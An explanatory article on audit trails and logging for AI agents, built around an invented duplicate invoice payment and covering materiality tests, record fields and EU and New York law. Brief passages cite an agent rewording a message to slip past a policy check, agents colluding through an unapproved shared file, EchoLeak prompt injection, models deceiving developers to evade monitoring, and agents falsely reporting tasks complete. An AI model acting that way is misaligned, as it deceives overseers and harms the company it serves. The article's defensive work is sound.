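# Reconstructing what an AI agent did: audit trails, task records and dashboards

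## What it takes to reconstruct an agent's actions

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It can run commands on a computer, search a database, send an email or pay a supplier, and it can hand parts of the work to other agents. Companies use agents because they work quickly and don't need supervision at each step, so nobody watches most of what they do. When an action turns out to matter, someone has to work out what happened from records. This applies to a disputed invoice as well as to the break-in of July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

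Auditors and computer-security staff have done this kind of work for decades, and much of their vocabulary also applies to agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for agent audit trails, argues that agents now take the kind of consequential, disputable actions that only human operators and cloud services used to take.

### How an agent run works

An agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and outputs text, and a harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

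The harness first builds a prompt from the user's instruction, a list of available tools, the current permissions and some facts about the working environment. The model then returns either a closing message or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command or sending a payment. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Codex gives the call and its result the same identifier so that a reader can pair them later. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a closing message such as "I added the file you asked for", which the harness treats as the end of the turn. Bolin points out that the main output of such a run is often the code it changed on the user's machine, and the message only signals that the run has stopped.

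The transcript is the step-by-step record of one run. It contains the instruction, any reasoning text, the tool calls and their results. It is usually the fullest account of the agent's side, but it can have gaps. Codex handles the model's reasoning partly as a readable summary and partly as an encrypted block. When a run becomes too long for the model to take in at once, Codex replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter stand-in, and the original detail survives only if it is stored elsewhere.

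Where that store sits matters too. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, at first ran the harness, the event history and the agent's workspace inside one container, a self-contained software environment. If the container failed, the session was lost. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, engineers could not tell a bug in the harness from a dropped network packet or an offline container, because all three looked the same in the event stream. The company then moved the history into an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The log is now outside both the harness and the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's commands run.

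Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that an operator can rebuild a whole run from the session log. This is true of everything that passed between the model, the harness and the tools. But a payment takes effect at a bank, and the log contains only the reply that came back.

The service an agent uses also keeps records. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, divide the evidence by who produces it. Software on the user's side records prompts and approvals, the agent's software records decisions, actions and handovers to other agents, and the service records what it executed. In their design, the service logs each request as it received it, regardless of what the agent reports having sent. The document is a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force that expires on 19 November 2026, so it shows where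 standards work is heading but is not binding.

### A payment made twice

The agent's record and the service's record can disagree even when neither is faulty. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) explain why by separating the response channel (what the agent sees) from the effect channel (what happened on the server). They call a tool atomic if its reply faithfully describes how the call changed the state of the world. Most agent software assumes that every tool is atomic, but this assumption fails when a connection times out after the server has begun work, an update takes a while to become visible, or only part of a batch goes through. Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, a guide for programmers who use its payment service, warns that after a failed connection the client may not know whether Stripe received or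 executed the request.

In an invented case, a company's agent handles 412 invoices in a day, normally making one payment request for each. At 10:02:11 it requests a payment of 48,000 euros to a supplier. The payment service executes the request, but the reply never arrives, and the harness returns a timeout error to the model. At 10:02:44 the agent requests the payment again and receives a success message. It marks the invoice "paid" on the task board, a shared list of work items with owners and statuses. The company's dashboard, a live display of counts, rates and alerts computed from underlying records, shows 99.8% success for the day, even though the bank has debited the company's account twice for the same invoice.

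| Record | What it measures | What it contains for this invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Calls the model made and replies the harness received | One timeout, then one success |
| Task board | The status someone last set | "Paid" |
| Dashboard | Share of payment requests that returned a success message | One failure among the day's 413 requests |
| Payment service's log | Requests received and executed | Two payments, both executed |
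| Bank's ledger | Money that left the account | Two debits of 48,000 euros |

Every row is accurate. The company did pay the invoice, and 412 successes out of 413 requests rounds to 99.8%. But the one request that the dashboard counts as a failure was a payment that went through. The bank's ledger alone doesn't reveal the mistake either, because two debits of the same amount to the same supplier could be for two invoices. To find the duplicate, someone has to compare the two debits with the single invoice.

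*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services, injecting faults of this sort and grading the outcomes against a ledger of what had taken effect. When told to perform each action exactly once, the strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of the cases where a timeout hid a completed request, because they nearly always checked the service's state before trying again. Two weaker models did so in 18%. If the first request was still in progress when the agent checked, the check found nothing, and the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of cases. These rates apply once a fault has occurred, and the study does not estimate how often such faults occur in live systems. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes with at least one duplicate, the agent declared the task completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain, which is more troubling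 for anyone who relies on an agent's closing message.

Li also tried letting the software beneath the model repeat failed requests automatically, as many programming libraries do. The share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The model receives no record of these retries. If the invoice agent's payment library had made the second attempt, a transcript of the model's calls and their results would contain one request and one success, with no timeout to suggest a problem.

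A standard way to prevent duplicates is for the client to attach an idempotency key, a unique label for the intended operation, so that the service executes requests with the same label only once. Neither request in the invented case has a key. When Li's simulated services accepted keys on every action that needed them, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Keys make duplicates rarer, but the company still needs records for the times when prevention fails.

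### Events, logs and trails

A material event is an action or omission with consequences large enough that a responsible person would need to know about it. In the invoice case, it is the second debit. Neither tool call would have been a material error on its own, since each was a reasonable request for a payment the company owed. *Agent Flight Recorder* makes the general point that the unit of harm is a sequence: what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, which person it consulted and where the command ran. Omissions are hard to capture in a record of actions. For example, an invoice that the agent never pays produces no payment request.

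A log is any stored sequence of event records, even if it is incomplete or unprotected. NIST's *audit log*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, requires little more than a chronological record of system activities. An audit trail has to meet a higher standard. One definition in NIST's *audit trail* requires enough records to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events from start to result. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for the payment-card industry, adds that the trail must be independently verifiable. In telecommunications, ATIS's *audit trail* covers attempted as well as completed accesses and describes a logical path linking the events. Together, these definitions make an audit trail a set of linked, protected records from which a third party can establish what happened and check that nothing is missing or altered.

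Many logs fall short of this because their entries lack detail. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits both the query and the data returned, so nobody can recover what the agent did. They also find that agent tools often leave out retries, approvals and handovers between agents, or represent them poorly.

Some records are more authoritative than others on a given fact. The Open Group's *System of Record* defines a system of record as one that contains or controls the authoritative source data. The bank's ledger is authoritative on how much money left an account, but the invoice and the purchase order establish how much the company owed. The company therefore needs two systems of record to establish that it overpaid. The task board and the dashboard are not the system of record for either amount.

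### Detection and reconstruction

Detection means noticing that something happened, while reconstruction means establishing what happened and when, which agent did it, on whose authority and with what effect. Either can succeed without the other. If the supplier called the next morning to report an extra 48,000 euros, the company would have detected the event without knowing its cause. Or the company might store every request and reply in full but never learn of the duplicate payment, because nobody had a reason to open the file.

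Detection and reconstruction also call for different records. A few well-chosen numbers may be enough for detection if they reach a person or an automatic check soon enough to be useful. Reconstruction requires details that are kept after the run ends, often about steps that seemed unimportant at the time. Nian and colleagues describe an office agent that reads customer records and then emails someone outside the company. The next day the recipient reports that the message contained information it should not have. The log includes the database query and the email but omits the steps between them, in which a policy check blocked a first version, the agent rewrote the message, and a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell an orderly approval from an agent that kept rewording its message until it got past the rule.

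### Four questions for an audit trail

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to that year's Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, define auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. Nian and colleagues divide the auditor's job into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The double payment suggests a slightly different list of four factual questions: what the agent attempted, what took effect, who authorised it and whether the record is complete. The first two are separate because what the agent attempted in that case differed from what took effect. Context is covered by the first and third questions, since earlier tries are part of what the agent attempted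 and approvals are part of who authorised it. Compliance is left out because it is a judgement someone makes after establishing the facts.

In the invoice case, the company can answer the first question from the transcript, which shows requests at 10:02:11 and 10:02:44. It has to go to the bank to answer the second. If it had relied only on records from the agent's side, it would have concluded that one attempt failed and one succeeded.

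It is harder to establish who authorized the payments. Someone at the company approved the invoice, and that approval covered one payment of 48,000 euros. But the agent's credentials allowed it to make payments in general, so the payment service had no reason to refuse the second request. Kuehlewind and Birkholz observe that ordinary logs contain entries such as "payment executed" without a link to the user's intent, the approval or the delegation. Such logs lack the delegation chain, which is the sequence of grants of authority from a person through one or more agents to the agent that acted. If the chain includes several agents, the service may have a record of only the last one.

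Completeness is the hardest of the four to establish, because a missing entry can mean that nothing happened or that the event wasn't recorded. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage measure does not distinguish these cases. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase of a run, but leave the measurement as an open problem. They also prove that a rule can become undecidable if a field it depends on is absent from all the relevant records, however many events the log contains. Suppose the harness had crashed at 10:02:12, before saving the first request, and a new copy had then paid the invoice again at 10:02:44. The agent's records would consistently show one request, one success and one invoice marked "paid". The gap would be visible only outside the company, in the payment service's log and the bank's ledger, which would each show two payments.

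## Deciding which events must be recorded

Nobody can reconstruct an event that left no record, so a company has to choose what to record before it knows which of its agents' actions will matter. Financial auditors face a similar problem, and they use the concept of materiality to decide which errors in a company's accounts are serious enough to correct.

### Materiality in financial auditing

*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) explains how staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, judge errors and omissions in financial statements. They consider a matter material if a reasonable person is substantially likely to see it as important. Under US accounting standards, an error or omission is material if correcting it would probably have changed or influenced the judgement of someone relying on the accounts. According to Thomson Reuters'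 *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality*, John White, a former SEC director, stressed in 2024 that the standard is "would" and not "could". Companies can therefore leave out trivial information without risking liability.

The bulletin responds to a rule of thumb that errors below 5% are immaterial. In its example, a company has overstated its net income by 4%, and management lets the error stand because no single item is off by more than 5%. The SEC staff accept 5% as a starting point but say the circumstances must also be considered. A small error can still be material if it turns a loss into a profit, affects compliance with a loan agreement or conceals an unlawful transaction.

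The same bulletin separates materiality from record-keeping. Companies under the US securities laws must keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail, even where the sums are immaterial. "Reasonable" here means the level of detail that would satisfy prudent officials in running their own affairs, and companies don't have to spend heavily to correct small errors. So the books contain far more than anyone has to disclose. A company can likewise record a wide range of agent events and use materiality to decide which ones should get a fuller record and which ones a person has to see.

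### Tests for an agent's actions

For an agent, the reasonable person is whoever is responsible for its work, such as the finance manager in the invoice case. The test is whether that manager would have acted differently on learning of the action, for example by stopping the run or calling the bank. Software can't apply this test to every tool call, so the company needs simpler tests that it can build into the harness.

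The most useful test is whether anyone can undo the action. A draft email can wait a week for someone to check it, but the company can't take back an email it has sent. The amount of money involved is the easiest thing to measure, but the SEC staff's warning about fixed percentages applies here too. Even a 200-euro payment to a supplier's newly changed bank account may be a fraudster checking that the change worked.

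Sending data outside the organisation is also usually irreversible, and the amount sent is a poor guide to its importance, since one short file can contain every password. Contact with outside people or systems matters even when no confidential data leaves, because an agent's email can accept an offer on the company's behalf, and an outside website can return text that the agent then treats as instructions.

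New privileges and credentials are material because of what they make possible later. Creating an access key does no immediate damage, but an investigator will need a record of it to explain anything someone does with the key. Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, has a fixed rule that blocks writes to its own permission files and another that requires approval for changes to the files that define its agents. Both rules are easy to enforce because they depend on the file's location and not on the content of the change.

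Changes to the records or the monitoring belong in the same group. If an agent switches off a log for one minute, nobody can later tell what else it did in that minute. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker who takes over an agent could erase the evidence of the takeover. Changes to an agent's stored instructions need similar care. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in Kiro's own service. Each time an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and adds it to every future session, so one bad entry could affect thousands of later runs.

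The last test concerns contact with other agents. Many companies split duties so that the person who adds a supplier to the system cannot also pay that supplier. If two agents hold these roles and start exchanging messages through a shared file that nobody set up for that purpose, the split no longer protects the company, even if each agent stays within its own permissions. But contact between agents is often useful. Somarouthu's team gives its agents a shared tracker so that ten agents looking at the same fault will file one report instead of ten. The company therefore needs a list of approved channels and can treat any exchange outside them as material.

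### Omissions, refusals and failed attempts

Accounting standards treat omissions like misstatements. An agent's omissions produce no tool call, so the company has to record what it expects, such as that an invoice falls due on 30 June or that a payment of a certain size needs a manager's approval. A scheduled check can then create an event when the date passes without a payment, or when a payment goes out without the approval.

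Refusals produce a tool call, but software that logs only completed actions will miss them. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design in which a supervising agent accepts or refuses every change its subagents propose. When it refuses a proposal, it logs the refusal and the rule the change would have broken. When it accepts one, it logs the new state of the system and a proof that all the rules still hold. Every decision produces exactly one entry, so an auditor could match the entries against the subagents' proposals and look for gaps.

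A refusal can change how later events should be read, even though on its own it may only show that a control worked. Suppose the payment software refuses a request for 60,000 euros because the agent's limit is 50,000, and the agent then pays the same supplier 30,000 euros twice. The two payments look like ordinary instalments unless the record includes the refusal, which makes them look like a way around the limit that the finance manager would want to know about.

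Failed attempts also need a record, because the action may have gone through and only the reply failed, as happened with the first payment in the invoice case.

### Small actions that add up

The SEC staff tell companies to judge each error separately and then all of them together, including small errors that recur over several years. The second step is more important with agents, because they can repeat a small action hundreds of times a day.

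Suppose the company treats any payment of 50,000 euros or more as material. The duplicate payment of 48,000 euros falls just below the line. The company then adds a cumulative rule: an alert goes out when payments to one supplier over the past seven days exceed 60,000 euros. If *x*ᵢ is the amount of a payment and *t*ᵢ is its time in days, the running total at time *t* is

S(*t*) = sum of all *x*ᵢ with *t* − 7 < *t*ᵢ ≤ *t*

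and the alert goes out when S(*t*) > 60,000. In the invoice case, assuming no other recent payments to the supplier, the total is 48,000 after the first request and 96,000 after the second, so the rule catches the duplicate. But this works only if the total includes requests with an unknown outcome. A harness that added up only the successful replies would arrive at 48,000 and stay silent.

The cumulative rule also covers a pattern that would never trigger the first rule. An agent that pays a supplier 9,000 euros three times a day sends 810,000 euros in 30 days, though no single payment is near 50,000. The cumulative total is 54,000 euros after two days and reaches 63,000 with the seventh payment, on the morning of the third day.

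An alert based on a single time window can still miss a steady run of smaller payments. A payment of 8,500 euros every day adds up to 59,500 over seven days, which never triggers the alert, but about 3.1 million over a year. A second limit of 250,000 euros over 90 days would catch this on the thirtieth day. The company also has to decide which payments to add together. If ten supplier entries share one bank account, the total for each supplier will look harmless while the total for the account does not. Refunds shouldn't reduce the total. The SEC staff say that a second error in the opposite direction doesn't cancel a material one, and similarly, a payment to one account followed by a refund from another isn't the same as no payment.

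Small reads of data also add up. An agent that reads 20 customer records at a time may never exceed a limit on large exports, but after 500 queries it has read 10,000 records.

All of these totals depend on records of actions that were immaterial when they happened. A company that logged only payments above 50,000 euros could not add up the smaller ones.

### Recording everything or a selection

One common answer is to record every action that changes something. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a proposal for designing computer systems around AI models, makes it a basic rule that every operation with a side effect must produce a traceable, auditable record. It compares this record to a database's log of each change. Read strictly, the rule leaves out actions that only look something up, although the accompanying explanation covers every tool call.

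The strict version would save a lot of space. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the fault-finding agent's tool calls are reads, so a log of changes alone would contain 31 of every 1,000 calls. This figure comes from one team's agent, whose job is to investigate. An agent that pays invoices would probably make a larger share of changes. Somarouthu calls the reads safe and reversible, but the team still logs every step, and each claim the agent posts links to the query behind it. In one case, the agent concluded that 96.5% of the errors from a new model came from two sections of the service. An engineer who doubted this could check it only by going back to the reads.

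Whether an agent broke a rule can also depend on what it read. Nian and colleagues say an audit record should cover database queries, along with file operations, external requests, approvals and handovers to other agents. One of their example rules forbids any external network call after the agent has accessed a certain class of data, unless the sensitive parts have been removed first. If the log omits the read, nobody can tell whether a later network call broke this rule.

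It is often impossible to tell in advance which reads will matter. Suppose the invoice agent opens an email at 09:40 that gives new bank details for a supplier, and at 10:02 pays that supplier's invoice into the new account. Both events look routine at the time, but if the email turns out to be a forgery, the read at 09:40 is the most important event of the day.

The main arguments against recording everything are the expense of storing and searching the records and the risk to privacy. The added delay is small. Nian and colleagues found that checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies the links showing where each piece of information came from as the most expensive part to record and query at scale. A complete copy of everything an invoice agent reads would also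 duplicate every supplier's bank details, giving thieves a second place to steal them from.

A sensible compromise is to write a short entry for every tool call, including reads, and to keep the full content only when a call meets one of the tests or brings in material from outside the company. The short entries preserve the order of events and let the company calculate the cumulative totals. An investigator can often retrieve internal data from the source system, but an email or web page from outside may have changed or disappeared by then, so the company needs its own copy.

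### What the law requires

The EU AI Act is the law that deals most directly with AI logs. Its *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. "High-risk" covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and certain AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider that supplies the system and the deployer that uses it to keep the logs they control. Article 19 sets a minimum period of six months for providers, and BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, gives the same minimum for deployers.

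These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through a July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment didn't change what the logging duties require. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a single lawful sale before the deadline exempts later copies. A tool for screening job applicants that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the Act requiring it to log anything.

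Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets purposes for the log but doesn't say which events to record. The log must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that recording the usual technical events, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, is not enough, because such logs miss confusion over who was responsible and human oversight that nobody exercised, which cause many serious failures. This is a plausible reading of the article's purposes, but the article's meaning remains open because regulators cannot enforce it until December 2027. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format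 in which every record must classify the action and give its outcome. The proposal is one person's draft and expires in February 2027.

California and New York instead require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the state. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Section 1422* (2026) of the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days rather than 72 hours, and that the two laws share some key definitions.

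New York's reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore needs to record when an alert went out, who read it and what that person concluded. Without this record, neither the developer nor the state can show whether the report was on time.

The RAISE Act defines critical safety incidents very narrowly. The main category is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than one billion dollars in damage. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside tests designed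 to provoke this, and only if it shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The Act doesn't define "materially". It requires a report but doesn't specify the event logs needed to support it. Its fines apply only to developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. Some laws require outside audits, but an auditor would need the same underlying records.

None of these AI laws covers the company in the invoice case, because it doesn't train frontier models and paying suppliers isn't one of the uses listed in Annex III. If its shares were listed in the United States, the ordinary duty to keep accurate books would apply to the agent's payments as it does to a clerk's. Beyond that, the company has to decide for itself which events to record.

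### A materiality table for the invoice agent

The limits below continue the worked example. Another company would set them according to its usual payments and the losses it could absorb.

| Event | Why it matters | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of 50,000 euros or more | Large and hard to reverse | Keeps a full record and alerts the finance manager |
| Payments to one supplier or bank account above 60,000 euros in 7 days or 250,000 in 90 | Small payments add up | Alerts the finance manager |
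| Change to a supplier's bank details | Redirects every later payment | Keeps the source email and alerts before the next payment |
| Supplier data sent outside the company | Nobody can recall it | Keeps a full record and alerts the data protection officer |
| New credential or permission for the agent | Makes other actions possible | Keeps a full record and alerts the security team |
| Change to logs, alerts or the agent's stored instructions | Hides or alters later actions | Keeps a full record elsewhere and alerts the security team |
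| Message to another agent outside approved channels | Can defeat the separation of duties | Keeps the message and alerts the security team |
| Refusal or timeout of a payment request | Changes the meaning of the next request | Keeps a full record and alerts if the agent tries the same invoice again |
| Invoice still unpaid after its due date | An omission leaves no tool call | Runs a daily check that creates an event |
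| Routine read of an invoice or email | May explain a later payment | Writes a short entry and keeps a copy of outside material |

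## What each record must contain

The company's materiality table shows which events need a full record and which need only a short entry. A full record must contain the thirteen fields below. A short entry can leave out the exact input and the state before and after the event, which take up most of the space.

| Field | Contents | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event number and sequence | A unique number and the event's place in its run | Is an entry missing? |
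| Time | Date and time to the millisecond, in a single time zone | Which bank entry matches which request? |
| Agent instance | The particular running copy of the agent | Which of several identical agents acted? |
| Model and configuration version | Model, standing instructions, settings, tools and harness version | Did a recent change cause the behaviour? |
| Task | The piece of work the event belongs to | Which invoice was the payment for? |
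| Parent event | The event that led to this one | What prompted the action? |
| Delegation chain | Each person and agent that passed on authority | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
| Permission relied on | The credential and its limits at that moment | Did the agent have the right to do this? |
| Exact input | Everything the model received before the call | Did a forged email or a missing fact mislead it? |
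| Tool call | Tool, version and parameters | What did the agent request? |
| Execution result | Reply, error or timeout | What did the harness learn? |
| State before and after | The relevant part of the affected system | What changed? |
| Human approval | Who decided, when, and what the screen displayed | What did that person agree to? |

### Order, identity and version

If events are numbered in sequence, a missing record leaves a gap, such as a jump from event 6 to event 8. A record missing from the end leaves no gap, so Sharif's draft format recommends a closing record that gives the total. Clock times can't replace sequence numbers, because two events can share a millisecond and the clocks on different machines drift apart. The format requires an alert when the drift exceeds 100 milliseconds. Times accurate to within 100 milliseconds are precise enough to match a payment to a bank entry,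 but two agents working on the same file could easily both act within that time.

An agent may handle a dozen other invoices between an approval and the payment, so an event's parent is often not the event just before it. Sharif's parent field, however, points to the previous record. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) instead links an action to the event that motivated it, such as a user's prompt, which is more useful to an investigator. Even this link doesn't prove a cause, because a trail can verify a sequence of events without showing that one caused another (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, 2026).

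Many systems start a new agent for each small job and delete it afterwards. This makes permanent credentials impractical, according to the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The record therefore has to identify the specific agent instance, which may no longer exist when someone investigates.

Each record must include the model's exact version, not just its name, along with its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and settings. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how xAI's Grok chatbot began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025. A change to the system prompt was responsible, so a record of the model version alone would not have shown the cause. To rerun an incident, investigators also need settings such as the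 random seed and the temperature, which controls how varied the model's outputs are. In a hypothetical case from Ojewale and colleagues, a bank investigating bad advice from its mortgage chatbot has to piece these facts together from configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

### What the model received and what changed

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show why records must contain exact inputs. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private data without any action by the user. Public advisories explained what happened but not why the model complied. To find out, investigators would need the email as the system took it in, the prompts at each intermediate step and the outputs. A copy from the mailbox may not be enough, because the harness can shorten or convert a message before the model receives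 it.

The state before and after is easy to overlook because it belongs to the tool, not the agent. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, investigators need to know what a shopping cart contained before, during and after the agent's visit. They also point out that an agent's browser snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. For the invoice agent, the most important state is the supplier's bank account details at the moment of payment, since someone may change them later.

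### Authority and approval

A valid permission doesn't show who asked for the action. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents involving agents, warns that an agent can faithfully carry out dangerous instructions from a trusted, authenticated user. In that case, the permission is valid, and only the delegation chain identifies the person responsible.

Permissions also change, so an investigator needs to know which were in force when the agent acted. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a separate record for every change, with the old and new permissions, the trigger, and the person or agent responsible. Anyone who reads these records in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment, even if that permission has since been revoked. Ezell and colleagues would also record whether the agent got access with the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account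 it created itself.

The chain is hardest to keep intact between companies. According to *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), current authorisation systems assume a single trust domain and few handovers, and they can't adequately express authority that agents pass on repeatedly.

The Singapore companion report finds that agent platforms are converging on one approval pattern, in which the agent pauses, presents structured information to a person, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests start to approve them without scrutiny. The record should therefore include an exact copy of what the screen displayed, the time the request appeared and the time the person answered. Suppose the finance manager saw only "Supplier 118: 48,000 euros" on a day when the supplier's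 bank account had changed. An entry that reads "approved by finance manager" would suggest that the manager had accepted the new account. If a manager approves sixty requests in two minutes, the recorded times show how little review each one got.

### Intent, attempt and outcome

A single record of a payment would mix three facts that come from different sources at different times. The intent is what the company wanted, which in the invoice case was one payment of 48,000 euros. An attempt is a request that the harness sent. The outcome is the change in the system of record, here the bank's ledger. The double payment has one intent, two attempts and two outcomes, which don't fit in a single row with a status column. The second reply would overwrite the first, and the timeout would be lost.

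With separate records, a program can find errors by counting. Each intent to pay once should lead to exactly one debit. Two debits mean a duplicate payment, and no debit by the due date means a missed one. A debit with no matching intent is the most alarming result, because nobody asked for the payment. The number of attempts doesn't affect this test, although it helps to explain what went wrong.

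The intent record should contain the instruction and the terms the manager approved. The model's reasoning text can go alongside, labelled as the agent's own account.

### Opening the record before the action

The harness should save a record of the attempt before it sends the request, and add a closing record when it receives a reply or gives up. If the harness crashes in between, the first record survives without a closing one. In the crash described earlier, the new copy of the harness could have found such a record from 10:02:11, showing that a payment might be under way.

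Sharif's second reason is that a refusal logged only after the event is no evidence that a control stopped anything. The draft's August revision therefore requires a refusal, or an escalation to a person, to be recorded before the action could run. For systems that count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, it also requires a record before every action that changes external state, moves money or hands work to another agent. A second record then gives the result.

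*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) shows how to add this logging to existing software. A wrapper around each tool function writes one entry before the function runs, another after it, and an error entry if it fails, so programmers don't have to put logging code into every tool. In the sample code, the error entry contains the function's name and the error, but its other fields hold default values and nothing links it to the entry written before the call. If an agent makes hundreds of payments a day, the entries for each attempt need to share an attempt number.

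The closing record also needs an "unknown" outcome. Sharif's list of outcomes includes "timeout" but nothing for an action that may or may not have taken effect. Under the draft, when a session crashes, monitoring software should add a closing record with the outcome "failure". The session did fail, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the last payment also failed.

Writing each record before the action means the agent can't act while the record store is down, unless the company accepts unrecorded actions. Payments can usually wait a few minutes. For routine reads, the harness could continue and save the entries later.

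### The records of the double payment

The records below follow the invoice case on an invented date, 18 June 2026. Records 2 to 6 share these values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Task | Pay invoice 2291 from supplier 118 |
| Agent instance | Invoice agent, copy 7 |
| Model and configuration version | Model 4.1, system prompt 12, temperature 0, harness 3.8, payment tool 2.2 |
| Delegation chain | Finance manager, then invoice agent |
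| Permission relied on | Payment credential 19, up to 50,000 euros per payment |

The other fields differ from record to record:

| No. | Time | Parent | Type | Contents | State of the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:51:30.000 | None | Approval | Finance manager approves one payment of 48,000 euros. Screen displayed the invoice, the supplier's name and the full account number | 48,000 owed, 0 paid |
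| 2 | 10:02:10.200 | 1 | Intent | Pay 48,000 euros once. Input: instruction, invoice and approval | 48,000 owed, 0 paid |
| 3 | 10:02:11.000 | 2 | Attempt A opens | Payment request: invoice 2291, supplier 118, 48,000 euros. Input: same as record 2 | 48,000 owed, 0 paid |
| 4 | 10:02:41.000 | 3 | Attempt A closes | No reply after 30 seconds, result unknown | Not checked |
| 5 | 10:02:44.000 | 4 | Attempt B opens | Same request as record 3. Input: same, plus the timeout error | Not checked |
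| 6 | 10:02:45.100 | 5 | Attempt B closes | Success, payment number 802 | Not checked |
| 7 | 18:00:00.000 | 2 | Outcome | Bank's ledger contains payments 801 and 802, each for 48,000 euros | 48,000 owed, 96,000 paid |

The approval screen's software writes record 1, and a separate program that reads the bank's ledger writes record 7.

Record 5 shows how the error happened. The model's input included the timeout, and the agent requested the payment again without checking whether the first had gone through. If the payment library had retried by itself, record 5 would have no new model input, and the investigator would look for the fault in the library. The words "not checked" are needed because an empty field could mean either that no check was made or that the harness failed to save the result.

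### How an idempotency key would have helped

In the invoice case, the harness would create an idempotency key, such as "invoice-2291-payment-1", along with the intent in record 2 and attach the key to both requests. The payment service looks up each key before it pays. At 10:02:11 the key is new, so the service makes the payment and saves the result under it. At 10:02:44 the service finds the key and returns the saved result without paying again. Record 6 would then contain payment number 801, and the evening check would find a single debit.

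The key would also expose the error if a service ignored it and paid twice. Two equal debits might be legitimate, but two executed payments with the same key are always a mistake, so a program only has to look for keys with more than one executed payment. For this to work, the payment service's log must record each key with the payment number that appears in the bank's ledger.

The protection depends on how the harness makes the key. If it creates a new key for every tool call, the agent's second request has a different key and the service pays again. If it builds the key from only the supplier and the amount, the service will treat a second, legitimate invoice for the same sum as a repeat and not pay it. Including the invoice number in the key solves this, together with an instalment number if the company pays in parts. Services keep keys for a limited time, so a retry after that can still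 cause a second payment.

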